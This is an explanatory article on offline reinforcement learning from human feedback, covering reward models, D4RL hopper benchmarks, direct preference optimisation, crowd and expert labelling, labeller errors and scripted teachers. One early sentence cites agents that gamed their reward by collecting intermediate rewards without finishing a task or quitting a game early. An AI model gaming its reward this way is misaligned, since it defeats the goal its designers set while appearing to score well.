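# Human preference labels and synthetic feedback in offline reinforcement learning from human feedback

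## How offline training from preferences works

Offline reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training an AI system on a fixed set of recordings of past behaviour and a fixed set of judgements about which of two recordings is better. The system learns to act in ways that were judged better, without a numerical goal from a designer and without trying anything out during training. The judgements may come from people, a program or another AI model, and many papers on "human feedback" report experiments that used no human judgements. Most research that compares these sources uses simulated robots, games and driving simulators, though a closely related method is common in training language models.

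In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that scores how well the system is doing after every step, but a good one is hard to write. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list cases in which agents collected intermediate rewards without ever finishing the task, or quit a game early to avoid losing points. Comparing two recordings of behaviour is easier for a person than writing a reward function. Using recordings also removes the need for trial and error on a real machine, which can be slow or unsafe. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) point out in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a labeller only has to watch a replay, because the recorded behaviour has already happened.

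### The hopper and its records

One example is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task is to hop forward as fast as it can. At every time step, the simulator supplies a state, which is a list of numbers for the position and speed of each part of the body. The robot responds with an action, a set of torques at its joints, and the simulator computes the next state. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and in current work it is usually a neural network. The reward for each step depends mostly on forward speed.

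A trajectory is one run, from the starting position until the hopper falls or time runs out. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. A segment is a short, continuous part of a trajectory.

An offline dataset is a fixed set of such trajectories, which the learner cannot add to. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) includes one called hopper-medium-replay, whose 200,920 steps record everything a hopper did as it learned, from random movement to moderate skill. In Shin and colleagues' formal version, the dataset contains states, actions and next states, but no rewards. An unknown true reward still defines success, but the learner's only information about it comes from a small number of comparisons between segments. The recorded behaviour need not be good, or even aimed at the current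 task.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual method has two stages. The first uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores any single step of behaviour. The second uses those scores to train the policy.

The first step is to choose pairs of segments from the stored data. The common baseline is to pick them at random. Alternatively, researchers train several reward models from different starting points and pick the pairs on which the models disagree. If a fraction *p* of the models favours one segment, the disagreement is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at an even split. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on a later version of hopper-medium-replay, with 100 labels from crowd workers each time. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the resulting policies averaged 42.75 with random pairs and 63.28 with disagreement pairs, over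 three seeds (random starting points for training). The choice of pairs can therefore matter a good deal when labels are few, though three runs are too few to establish the exact size of the gap.

A labeller then compares the two segments. The label is (1, 0) if the first segment is better, (0, 1) if the second is, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Labels can also show how strong a preference is, and Yuan and colleagues give (0.75, 0.25) as the code for a slight one.

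To learn from these labels the reward model needs a rule that connects scores with preferences. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write σ⁰ and σ¹ for the two segments and r̂ for the reward model's score of one step. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers σ¹ is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^0, a_t^0)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right)}$$

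Training adjusts the network to make the actual labels as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labelled pairs:

$$L = -\left[\, y(0)\log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) + y(1)\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0)\,\right]$$

where y(0) and y(1) are the two numbers in the label.

Suppose the reward model currently gives the four steps of hopper segment A scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and gives each of the four steps of segment B a score of 0.5. The sums are 3 and 2, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is e³ / (e³ + e²), or 0.731. If the labeller prefers A, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the labeller prefers B, it is −log 0.269 = 1.313. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.813. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the sums determines how strongly each answer changes that gap. A label for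 A widens the gap, with a slope of size 0.269. A label for B narrows it, with a slope of size 0.731. A tie also narrows it, with a slope of size 0.231, because the loss for a tie is lowest when the sums are equal.

Because the formula gives a probability, it allows for some labels that contradict the scores. At a gap of 1, it predicts that about 27 labels in 100 will favor the lower-scoring option, so a single odd label does little harm if the labels on other pairs outweigh it.

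The formula depends only on the difference between the two segments' summed scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every step does not change any predicted preference between segments of equal length. It can, however, change which policy is best. A hopper run ends when the robot falls, so a constant bonus per step makes staying upright worth more relative to speed. Comparisons of equally long segments cannot determine how large that bonus should be.

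The label also applies to a whole segment and doesn't show which step earned it. The reward model has to infer that from many overlapping comparisons. Yuan and colleagues used two designs for robot data. One is a small network that scores each step separately, between −1 and 1, with three copies used together for stability. The other is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, which processes the steps leading up to each moment and learns how much weight to give each step. It suits tasks in which one event, such as reaching a goal, decides the comparison.

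### Scoring the store and training the policy

Once the reward model fits the labels, it scores every recorded step, including the large majority that no labeller saw. These scores supply the rewards missing from the dataset, so any offline reinforcement learning algorithm can then use it to train a policy.

The more familiar form of learning from human feedback is a loop. In the generic version that Kaufmann and colleagues describe in their survey, the policy generates new trajectories, a labeller compares some of them, the reward model is updated, and the policy trains on the revised scores. Offline training goes from labels to reward model to policy once, or at most returns to the same stored data for more labels. This is simpler and safer, but no labeller sees what the finished policy does, so there is no natural point at which to correct an error in the reward model. Both forms share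 a related weakness, according to the same survey. The reward model learns to rank segments but is used to guide a policy, and this mismatch can lead to suboptimal policies.

Still, the method can produce behaviour that nobody recorded. Shin and colleagues used recordings of a simulated ball moving between random points in an open maze. One of them labelled pairs of segments, preferring counter-clockwise movement. The trained policy joined pieces of many trips to circle the maze continuously, though no recorded segment contained a full circuit.

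Training a policy on a fixed store is difficult whatever the source of the reward, because the algorithm cannot try actions to check its estimates of their value. Most algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and V(s), the return to expect from the state as a whole. They then favour actions with a high Q. For an action that never occurs in the store, Q is an extrapolation, and the algorithm tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated. An online learner would try such an action, do badly and lower the estimate. Fu and colleagues tested soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, on the hopper. It reached a return of 3,234 with fresh data, but only 5.7 when trained on a fixed million steps from a moderately skilled hopper. Behavioural cloning, which simply copies the recorded actions, reached 923.5 on the same steps.

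Offline algorithms therefore keep the policy near the recorded actions. Four of them recur in the research on preference labels:

- **CQL (conservative Q-learning)** lowers the Q estimates of actions outside the store, so that untested actions stop looking attractive. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026), which runs CQL and IQL on the same task, describes this explicit penalty as the main contrast between them.
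- **TD3BC** trains the policy towards actions with a high Q and adds a penalty for departing from the action in the record. The name joins an online algorithm, TD3, to behavioural cloning.
- **AWR (advantage-weighted regression)** copies recorded actions but gives more weight to the better ones. In the form that *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) sets out, the weight is exp(β(Q − V)): at β = 0 the policy copies everything equally, and at a high β it copies little except the best. If every reward is zero, Shin and colleagues show, AWR turns into plain behavioural cloning.
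- **IQL (implicit Q-learning)**, from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never evaluates an action outside the store. It estimates V with a lopsided squared error that leans towards the better recorded actions, uses that V to learn Q, and extracts the policy by the same weighted copying as AWR.

Suppose the store contains two equally common actions for some state, worth 0 and 10. An ordinary average puts the value of the state at 5, but IQL's lopsided error gives a higher estimate. With the lean set to 0.7, errors count for 0.7 when an action is worth more than the estimate and 0.3 when it is worth less, so the estimate settles at 7. With the lean at 0.9, it settles at 9. Raising the lean moves the estimate toward the value of the best recorded action without any search over unrecorded ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes IQL's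 popularity to its being comparatively simple, stable and effective.

### D4RL and the normalised score

Most comparisons between label sources in control tasks use D4RL. It pairs fixed datasets with the simulators that produced them, so researchers can train a policy offline and then test it in the simulator. It covers the hopper and other running robots, mazes, a robot hand, a kitchen, traffic and driving. The word "human" in some of its dataset names means that a person supplied the movements, for instance by demonstrating how to open a door. It doesn't indicate who judged them.

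The D4RL files do include a reward for every step, the task reward that the benchmark's designers wrote. Experiments on preferences hide it from the learner and bring it back for the final test. For that test Fu and colleagues defined a normalised score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On the hopper the expert return is 3,234.3 and the random return is about −20, so the behavioural cloning result of 923.5 becomes 29.0. The hopper datasets differ in who was hopping, and the results of plain copying differ accordingly:

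| Hopper dataset | Source of the behaviour | Steps | Return from copying | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | an untrained policy | 1,000,000 | 299.4 | 9.8 |
| medium | a policy whose training stopped early | 1,000,000 | 923.5 | 29.0 |
| medium-replay | all practice up to the medium level | 200,920 | 364.4 | 11.8 |
| medium-expert | weaker and expert behaviour in equal parts | 2,000,000 | 3,621.2 | 111.9 |

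Scores can exceed 100, as the last row shows, because the expert is only a reference point. A more serious limit is that the score measures success by the designers' reward, so it would not reflect whether a labeller who wanted a graceful hop got one.

D4RL is ageing, too. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) say it is still the default benchmark for offline learning, but its datasets depend on simulator software that nobody maintains. They rebuilt its maze, hand and kitchen tasks on current software, with data that does not match the original exactly, and recorded new datasets from scratch for the running robots. On their new hopper "medium" data, behavioural cloning scores 94.5, against 29.0 in the table above. Two papers can use the same dataset name for quite different tests. Here, the recorded behaviour is different, the new scale uses its own expert, and they report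 the best score during training, where others often report the last.

### Direct preference optimisation

Language models can learn from the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model. The state is a prompt *x*, the action is a whole response *y*, and the label marks which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The older method follows the two-stage plan. It fits a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the language model's responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the language model before this training. A constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

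Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that this second stage has an exact solution on paper. The best policy for a reward r is the reference model, reweighted towards responses with a high reward. In logarithms:

$$\log \pi^* = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, and nobody can compute it in practice. But the equation also runs backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy: r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write h(y) for the logarithm of π_θ/π_ref, where π_θ is the probability that the policy in training gives to a response y and π_ref the probability that the reference model gives it. With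 y_w for the preferred response, y_l for the rejected one, and σ now standing for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, the loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w) - \beta\,h(y_l)\big)$$

This is the same cross-entropy loss as in the hopper example, with β times a log-ratio in place of the summed reward. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. To reach the hopper example's loss of 0.313, the bracket must equal 1. With β at 0.1, the policy must then favour the preferred response over the rejected one about 22,000 times more strongly than the reference model does. Small changes can produce this ratio because a response consists of many tokens (words or pieces of words). Raising the probability of each of 200 tokens by 5% is nearly enough.

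Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train than the older one.

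DPO on a fixed preference dataset is offline in the same sense as the hopper's training. The responses already exist, often from another model, and the policy never writes new ones to be judged. Rafailov and colleagues call the data an "offline dataset of preferences". When the model that wrote the responses is not available, they address the mismatch between the reference model and the data by first training the reference model to imitate the preferred responses. The older route is only partly offline, because its labels may also be fixed but the model writes new responses throughout training and the reward model scores them.

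Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training with the same loss and the same original preference comparisons. They changed only the source of the responses, which was a fixed dataset for offline training and the current policy for online training. On four public datasets, online training reached a higher peak and generally did better at an equal distance from the starting model, as scored by a separate preference model. The offline policies were better at telling good responses from bad ones but worse at writing good ones. The models were not the strongest available at the time, so the size of the gap may not hold for current ones, but the split between judging and writing is a reason not to treat a low training loss as evidence of good behaviour.

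### Two meanings of "synthetic"

This process works the same way whether or not a person supplies the labels. Papers often call labels that don't come from people "synthetic", a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse.

In research on control tasks, "synthetic" usually refers to labels from a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the hidden task reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the higher total. Yuan and colleagues use "synthetic labels" in this sense, as do Shin and colleagues, who use the true reward in training only to generate such labels. In work on language models, "synthetic" usually refers to AI labels. Rafailov and colleagues describe "synthetic preference data" that a language model generates, with a written rubric as the only human guidance.

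A scripted teacher needs a task reward to produce its labels. It is useful for research because it can answer any number of questions at almost no cost and the right answers are known. But preference learning is meant for tasks where nobody has been able to write the reward down, and a scripted teacher can't label those. Anyone who had the reward could train on it directly and skip the labels. An AI label needs no task reward, so a model that reads two responses, or looks at images of two hops, can stand in for a person on a task that nobody has formalised. The model can also make mistakes that neither a person nor a script would make.

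Evidence about one therefore does not automatically carry over to the other. If a hopper policy scores 90 after training on scripted labels, the result shows that the learning method works when the labels follow the task reward without error and the test uses that same reward. It does not show how well the policy would have done with labels from a vision-language model that had to judge speed and balance from a few frames. Likewise, a language model's agreement with people's choices between two summaries is no evidence about whether a sum of simulator rewards matches people's choices between two hops.

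## Collecting preference labels from people

To collect preference labels from people, researchers show them recordings, explain what counts as better, and store the answers in a form that a reward model can learn from. In control tasks, some researchers pay crowd workers and check their answers, while others label a few hundred pairs themselves.

### From two clips to a stored label

Uni-RLHF, the platform that Yuan and colleagues built, collects labels from crowd workers through a website with a shared database. Its query sampler picks two segments from an offline dataset, and the site plays them side by side as short videos with a description of the task. The worker chooses the left clip, the right clip or "equal". The software saves the segments and the answer as a triple, (σ⁰, σ¹, y), where y is the label in the number code described earlier.

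For the hopper, each clip shows 200 steps and lasts four seconds. The instructions define the goal as moving as far to the right as possible while using little energy. If both robots hop steadily, the one that gets farther is better. If only one hops steadily, that one is better. If both are unsteady, the better one keeps a normal posture for longer or moves farther. Workers may choose "equal" only if these rules do not identify a better robot.

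Suppose the left hopper covers three metres but lands off balance, and the right one covers two metres with clean landings. The worker chooses the right clip, so the label is (0, 1). Energy use hardly affects the choice, because none of the rules covers it and workers can't see torque in a video. The stored triple doesn't record why the worker chose that clip or how long the choice took.

Yuan and colleagues recruited about 100 paid workers, aged 18 to 45 and from many professions. None had experience with reinforcement learning or robotics. Those who labelled Atari games first had to play the game for at least ten minutes. The workers labelled 30 datasets of 2,000 pairs each, except for one of 4,000. The total was 62,000 pairs, or about 16 million steps of behaviour counting both clips in each pair.

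The platform accepts four other kinds of feedback. Workers can compare two clips on separate attributes, such as speed, stride and how human the movement looks. They can also rate a single clip as good, average or bad, draw boxes around the objects that matter in an image, or mark important moments in a recording, such as picking up a key. The large collection consists almost entirely of plain comparisons, which are simple to explain and work for nearly any task. The exception is the set of 4,000 pairs, in which workers compared clips of a walking robot on five attributes.

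### What 98% agreement means

Yuan and colleagues expected noisy answers from beginners, so for each task they labelled five example pairs themselves and explained their reasoning in detail. They also included a small set of pairs with expert answers and discarded work that fell below a set accuracy. During labelling, they looked for common problems and improved the task descriptions.

They tested these safeguards in the driving simulator SMARTS, on a task where a car turns left at an intersection and joins a particular lane. Experts first labelled 300 segments. The team then ran five rounds of crowd labelling, of 100 segments each, under three conditions. In the first, workers saw only the task description. In the second, they also saw the five worked examples, and in the third, the team applied its filters as well. Each addition clearly improved accuracy, and agreement with the experts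 finally reached 98%.

This is good evidence that people with no background in robotics can apply the authors' criteria almost exactly as the authors do. Some of this agreement comes from the filters, which are meant to remove work that disagrees with the experts. The criteria are also unusually definite, and a program given the cars' positions and speeds could apply them. A car that reaches the finish beats one that does not, and a car that leaves the road or hits something loses to one that does neither. If these rules don't settle the comparison, the car with the higher average speed wins. Workers may choose "equal" only when the speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second.

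The 98% figure therefore provides little evidence about tasks where the criterion is a matter of taste, such as whether a walk looks human. It also does not measure whether the rules are good. A passenger might prefer a slower and smoother turn, but a worker who preferred that turn would have been counted as wrong.

### Researchers who label for themselves

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, labelled every pair themselves. They argued that control tasks need better labels than crowd work tends to give, and that training workers takes a lot of effort. Their label sets are small:

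- 100 or 1,000 pairs per dataset for AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal
- 100 or 500 pairs for the hopper and for a two-legged walker
- 100 or 500 pairs for a robot arm that lifts a cube or moves a can

Each clip lasts three seconds, or 100 steps, and the labeller can choose a neutral answer. Kim and colleagues also followed written rules. For the hopper, they ranked a steady landing above distance, as the Uni-RLHF instructions later did.

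*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reused these labels for the hopper, the walker and a robot hand that turns a pen. Its method, DPPO (different from DPO), trains a policy to act more like the preferred segments than the rejected ones, without fitting a reward model first.

An and colleagues made their own labels where they found no public ones. They labelled 500 pairs for one dataset of the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, and 100 pairs for another. They also labelled 100 pairs for each of two kitchen datasets, in which a robot arm has to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a light and open a cabinet, in that order. They preferred the attempt in which the arm completed more of these steps in order. If two attempts tied, they preferred the one in which the arm spent less effort on two irrelevant tasks.

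The half-cheetah shows how much preference labels depend on the instructions. An and colleagues put distance first and used a stable posture to break ties. Yuan and colleagues told their workers to prefer a robot that runs normally over an unsteady one, and to compare distance only if both run well. If one cheetah staggers a long way while another runs steadily but covers less ground, a worker following An and colleagues' rules would prefer the first, a worker following Yuan and colleagues' rules would prefer the second, and both choices would be recorded as correct human labels.

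Researchers still use both expert label sets. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) trained on Kim and colleagues' labels for the hopper, walker and robot hand, and on An and colleagues' labels for the kitchen. They left out AntMaze because An and colleagues had found a bug in it. Its recordings are based on a goal that moves from run to run, but the test always uses one fixed goal.

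Authors still act as labellers in new work. For *STAIR* (2025), they compared 20 pairs of clips per task in one experiment. In another, they judged whether the two clips in a pair showed the same stage of a task, for 50 pairs per task. They shuffled these pairs so that no labeller knew which algorithm had chosen each pair.

Authors who label the data themselves understand the task and have good reason to be careful. They also know which behavior earns reward on the benchmark, and their written criteria tend to follow it. Rajaram and colleagues point out that the hopper instructions closely match a reward for speed and stability. Such labels are useful for testing a learning method under good conditions, but they don't reliably show what an outsider would have preferred.

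### How labellers go wrong

*On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, 2023) lists the problems that arise when real people give the labels. For several of these problems, the team knew of no study that had measured the effect in this kind of training. The paper is separate from Kaufmann's survey of the same year.

A labeller may misunderstand what the robot is supposed to do. Researchers have tried to prevent this with in-person sessions, detailed guidelines, and chats in which labellers can ask questions. A labeller who understands the task may still misread the video. In one early experiment that Kaufmann and colleagues cite, people could not judge depth in a flat image, and the learned reward did not capture the behaviour the researchers wanted.

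Clips can also be too short to judge. The human study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), where people rated clips instead of comparing them, limited clips to 200 steps because 50 did not show enough. In *STAIR*, the researchers compared clips of only 20 steps, which lasted about a second. A step covers different amounts of time in different tasks, so no single number of steps suits them all.

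**Response bias.** People tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, to favour the first or last option, or to settle for a quick answer. An extreme case is "straightlining", giving the same answer every time. Kaufmann and colleagues found no study measuring any of these habits in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Filters like those in Uni-RLHF should catch a worker who always presses "left", but a slight bias toward one side would be much harder to detect.

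**Fatigue, motivation and distraction.** Nobody had measured these factors in this setting either, according to the same paper. In survey research, one study found that people's answers changed severely in the later stages of a labelling task. More recent experiments still tend to avoid fatigue instead of measuring it. *CRED* (2026) asked 25 participants only six preference questions per task, and limited the number of conditions to keep them from tiring. This protects the experiment but doesn't show how good people's labels would be after hundreds of questions in one session.

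A person may take seconds or minutes to answer, and this delay can cause problems in online training. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a training run that was disrupted when one labeller departed from the usual schedule. Offline training largely avoids the problem because it can start after all the labels are collected.

Recent studies have measured how inconsistent one person's feedback can be, though not with pairs of robot clips. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave feedback in real time while an AI system played simple games. The same person often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at moments at least 100 steps apart. Part of the reason may be that a person's standards shift during a session. Comparing two clips side by side should reduce that problem, since the same standard applies to both.

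In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), people judged some moral scenarios more than once. They changed their answers more often on difficult scenarios, and they disagreed with one another more on scenarios where answers were unstable. If the same holds when people compare robot behaviors, errors will cluster in pairs that are close in quality, where a wrong label matters least.

Response times could help to identify such pairs. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses 31,854 comparisons by 25 people, who chose which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices gave almost no information about the size of the difference, while response times gave a little, about 0.035 bits per comparison, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.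 Judging angles is much simpler than judging behaviour, but recording response times takes no extra effort, and a plain preference triple doesn't include them.

Rajaram and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of about 25% between labellers, and estimates of realistic error rates from 5% to 38%. These figures come largely from work on language models. Labellers can also disagree with the researchers. In one language study that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, paid workers agreed with the researchers on 38% of items in a sentiment task and 46% in a summarisation task. The workers chose the best of four texts, so guessing would have given 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time on a small subset of the tasks, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from differences in taste rather than carelessness.

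Comparable figures for control tasks are scarce. Most of the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed used fewer than 20 labellers, and many included no information about who the labellers were.

The labeling interface sometimes influences people's answers. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots, and the screen showed each clip's total task reward as a reference for close calls. The researchers also asked them to avoid the "equal" button. In some comparisons, most of the volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect, so they were not simply copying the number. But a volunteer who could not decide was likely to choose the clip with the higher reward, and that label then came from the task reward. Such labels cannot give a fair estimate of how often people and scripted teachers agree.

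### What labelling errors do to a policy

Rajaram and colleagues tested the effect of errors directly. They took the existing expert labels, reversed 10%, 20% or 40% of those that were not ties, and trained policies on the result with eight seeds each. These are the normalised scores for Kim and colleagues' reward model, with IQL as the training algorithm:

| Dataset | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 40% |
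|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 74.5 | 86.3 | 49.8 | 58.7 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 109.7 | 109.9 | 109.4 | 93.7 |

On the hopper data, the score fell by a third when 20% of the labels were wrong. The results also varied a lot between seeds, which probably explains why a few errors seem to help and why the score looks better with 40% errors than with 20%. On the walker data, where half of the recorded behaviour came from an expert, errors made almost no difference until they reached 40%, so the harm from a given error rate can depend on the dataset.

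The effect of wrong labels also depends on the learning method. Rajaram and colleagues' own method learns what the preferred clips have in common and rewards behaviour that resembles them, rather than relying on individual pairs. On the hopper data it scored 84.7 with the original labels and 82.9 with a fifth of them reversed. It too did worse with 40% reversed, scoring 65.8.

Random reversals are only a rough model of human error. They affect easy pairs as often as hard ones, while people probably make most of their mistakes on hard pairs, so the test may be too harsh. It is also too mild in one way, because random errors partly cancel out and shared errors do not. If every labeller misjudges depth in the same way, more labels will not correct the mistake. The "no labels reversed" column also reflects any mistakes the original labellers made.

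### Time, money and expertise

A single comparison takes a few seconds. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) report how long they took to teach simulated robots three new movements. They also cite a well-known 2017 experiment in which researchers taught the hopper to do a backflip. The table compares these figures with the longest times Kim and colleagues report.

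| Labels for | Number of labels | Time | Seconds per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper backflip (2017) | 900 | under 1 hour | under 4 |
| Large AntMaze, Kim and colleagues | 1,000 | 1–2 hours | 3.6–7.2 |
| Hopper or walker, medium-expert, Kim and colleagues | 100 | 1–2 hours | 36–72 |
| Half-cheetah standing up, Kompatscher and colleagues | 601 | about 35 minutes | 3.5 |
| Walker doing the splits, Kompatscher and colleagues | 616 | 40 minutes | 3.9 |
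| Hopper double backflip, Kompatscher and colleagues | 1,032 | 34 minutes | 2.0 |

The labeling times in Kim and colleagues' study seem to be rough estimates. The researchers report ten minutes or less for all the other label sets, including some with 500 pairs. That would allow at most 1.2 seconds per pair, although each clip lasts three seconds.

Kompatscher and colleagues' figures are low because each answer from a user produces several labels. Users sort clips into two groups and judge which group is better, and the software converts that judgment into pairwise labels. In their study with expert users, this produced 86.7% more labels than comparing clips in pairs for the same amount of time.

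However, those labels may not all be as useful. In a simulation with scripted labellers, each method received the same number of labels. When an algorithm chose the groups, the policies were worse than with ordinary pairs. When the simulated user chose them, the policies were somewhat better, though the difference could have been chance. The number of labels per hour is therefore not enough to compare two ways of collecting them.

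Studies with outside participants also need time for more than labelling. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, each person's session took about an hour, including consent, instructions, a practice round and, for most participants, a survey about workload.

Cost figures are harder to find. Yuan and colleagues paid their workers but do not report the wage or the hours, and researchers who label their own data rarely estimate what their time cost. Playing all 62,000 Uni-RLHF pairs once would take 60 hours. If a worker needs ten seconds per pair, labelling them would take about 172 hours and cost roughly $2,600 at an assumed $15 an hour. The true cost would be higher because it would include training, discarded work and the experts' time. Higher pay does not necessarily improve the labels. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research in which higher wages increased the amount of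 labelling but not its quality, and several studies in which bonuses for good work made no difference.

Expert time is probably the scarcer resource, and crowd workers reduce the need for it but do not remove it. For Uni-RLHF, experts wrote the rules for every task, labeled and explained five examples for each, prepared the pairs used as a check, and reviewed the answers as they came in. This much work makes sense for 2,000 pairs per task, but much less so for 100, which an expert can label in ten minutes.

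For some tasks, only a specialist can tell which behaviour is better. Kompatscher and colleagues give doctors as an example, and say that even teaching a simulated robot to walk forward takes more than 700 ordinary comparisons. At four seconds each, those would take a doctor about 47 minutes, and any task that needs a doctor's judgement would be far more complex than walking.

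## Labels computed from a known reward, and why people disagree with them

A scripted teacher can supply labels without the cost and errors of human labelling. Its rule is to prefer the segment with the larger total task reward:

$$y = \begin{cases} (1,0) & \text{if } \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t^0, a_t^0) > \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t^1, a_t^1) \\ (0,1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here r is the task reward and H is the number of steps in a segment. The learner receives the label y but never the sums. This rule labels the second segment as preferred when the sums are equal, unless the programmer handles ties separately.

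In *B-Pref* (2021), Lee, Smith and colleagues explain that researchers use such programs because testing every new algorithm on real people would be far too slow. A person's reward function is also unknown, so researchers can't measure exactly how well a finished policy satisfies it. With a scripted teacher, they can score the policy using the same reward that produced the labels. Lee and colleagues divide the policy's return by the return of a policy trained directly on the task reward, so a result of 1 means that the two policies earned the same return.

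The labels are also free, instant and repeatable. Two teams that give the program the same pairs get the same labels, so any difference in their results must come from something other than the labels.

Researchers still use scripted teachers. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for scripted and human labels side by side. An and colleagues include scripted labels only "for reference purposes" because they consider them less realistic than human labels, and they warn against treating the two as interchangeable.

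### Adding human imperfections to the program

A person would not always choose the segment with the larger sum, even when trying to. B-Pref, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues built, therefore includes teachers that are imperfect in five ways. Two of the imperfections, random choice and short-sightedness, are part of one formula:

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s_t^0, a_t^0)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s_t^0, a_t^0)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right)}$$

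The constant β controls randomness. At β = 0 the program chooses either clip with equal probability, and as β grows it chooses the one with the larger sum more reliably. The constant γ controls short-sightedness. At γ = 1 every step counts equally, and below 1 later steps count more, as they might for a person who mostly remembers the end of a clip. The usual discount factor instead gives later steps less weight.

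The other three imperfections are separate rules:

- **Skipping:** the program discards the pair if the larger of the two sums is below a threshold, δ_skip. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
- **Ties:** the program returns (0.5, 0.5) if the sums differ by less than another threshold, δ_equal.
- **Mistakes:** the program reverses its answer with probability ε.

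Suppose hopper A starts fast and then stumbles, earning task rewards of 1.5, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1 over four steps. Hopper B starts slowly and speeds up, earning 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1. The sums are 3.0 and 2.7. B-Pref changes one setting at a time, which gives these answers:

| Teacher | Setting | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | β → ∞, γ = 1 | 3.0 > 2.7 | A |
| Random choice | β = 1 | 1 / (1 + e^−0.3) = 0.574 | A 57% of the time, B 43% |
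| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | 2.36 < 2.44 | B |
| Skipping | δ_skip = 3.5 | 3.0 < 3.5 | none |
| Ties | δ_equal = 0.4 | 3.0 − 2.7 < 0.4 | tie |
| Mistakes | ε = 0.1 | reverses one answer in ten | A 90% of the time, B 10% |

The values of β, γ and ε are B-Pref's own. The skip threshold is an arbitrary choice for this example. For the tie threshold, *RIME* (2024) gives a rule that follows B-Pref:

$$\delta_{\text{equal}} = \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}} \times 0.1$$

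T is the length of a full run and R_avg is the average return of the current policy. If the policy earns 1,000 over 1,000 steps, a four-step segment earns 4 on average, so the threshold is 0.4. The threshold rises as the policy improves. In offline training there may be no policy yet at labelling time, so a researcher would need another reference, such as the dataset's average return.

In this example the short-sighted weighting only just changes the answer, because the segments are short. In a clip of 100 steps, γ = 0.9 gives the last ten steps about 65% of the total weight and the first half almost none.

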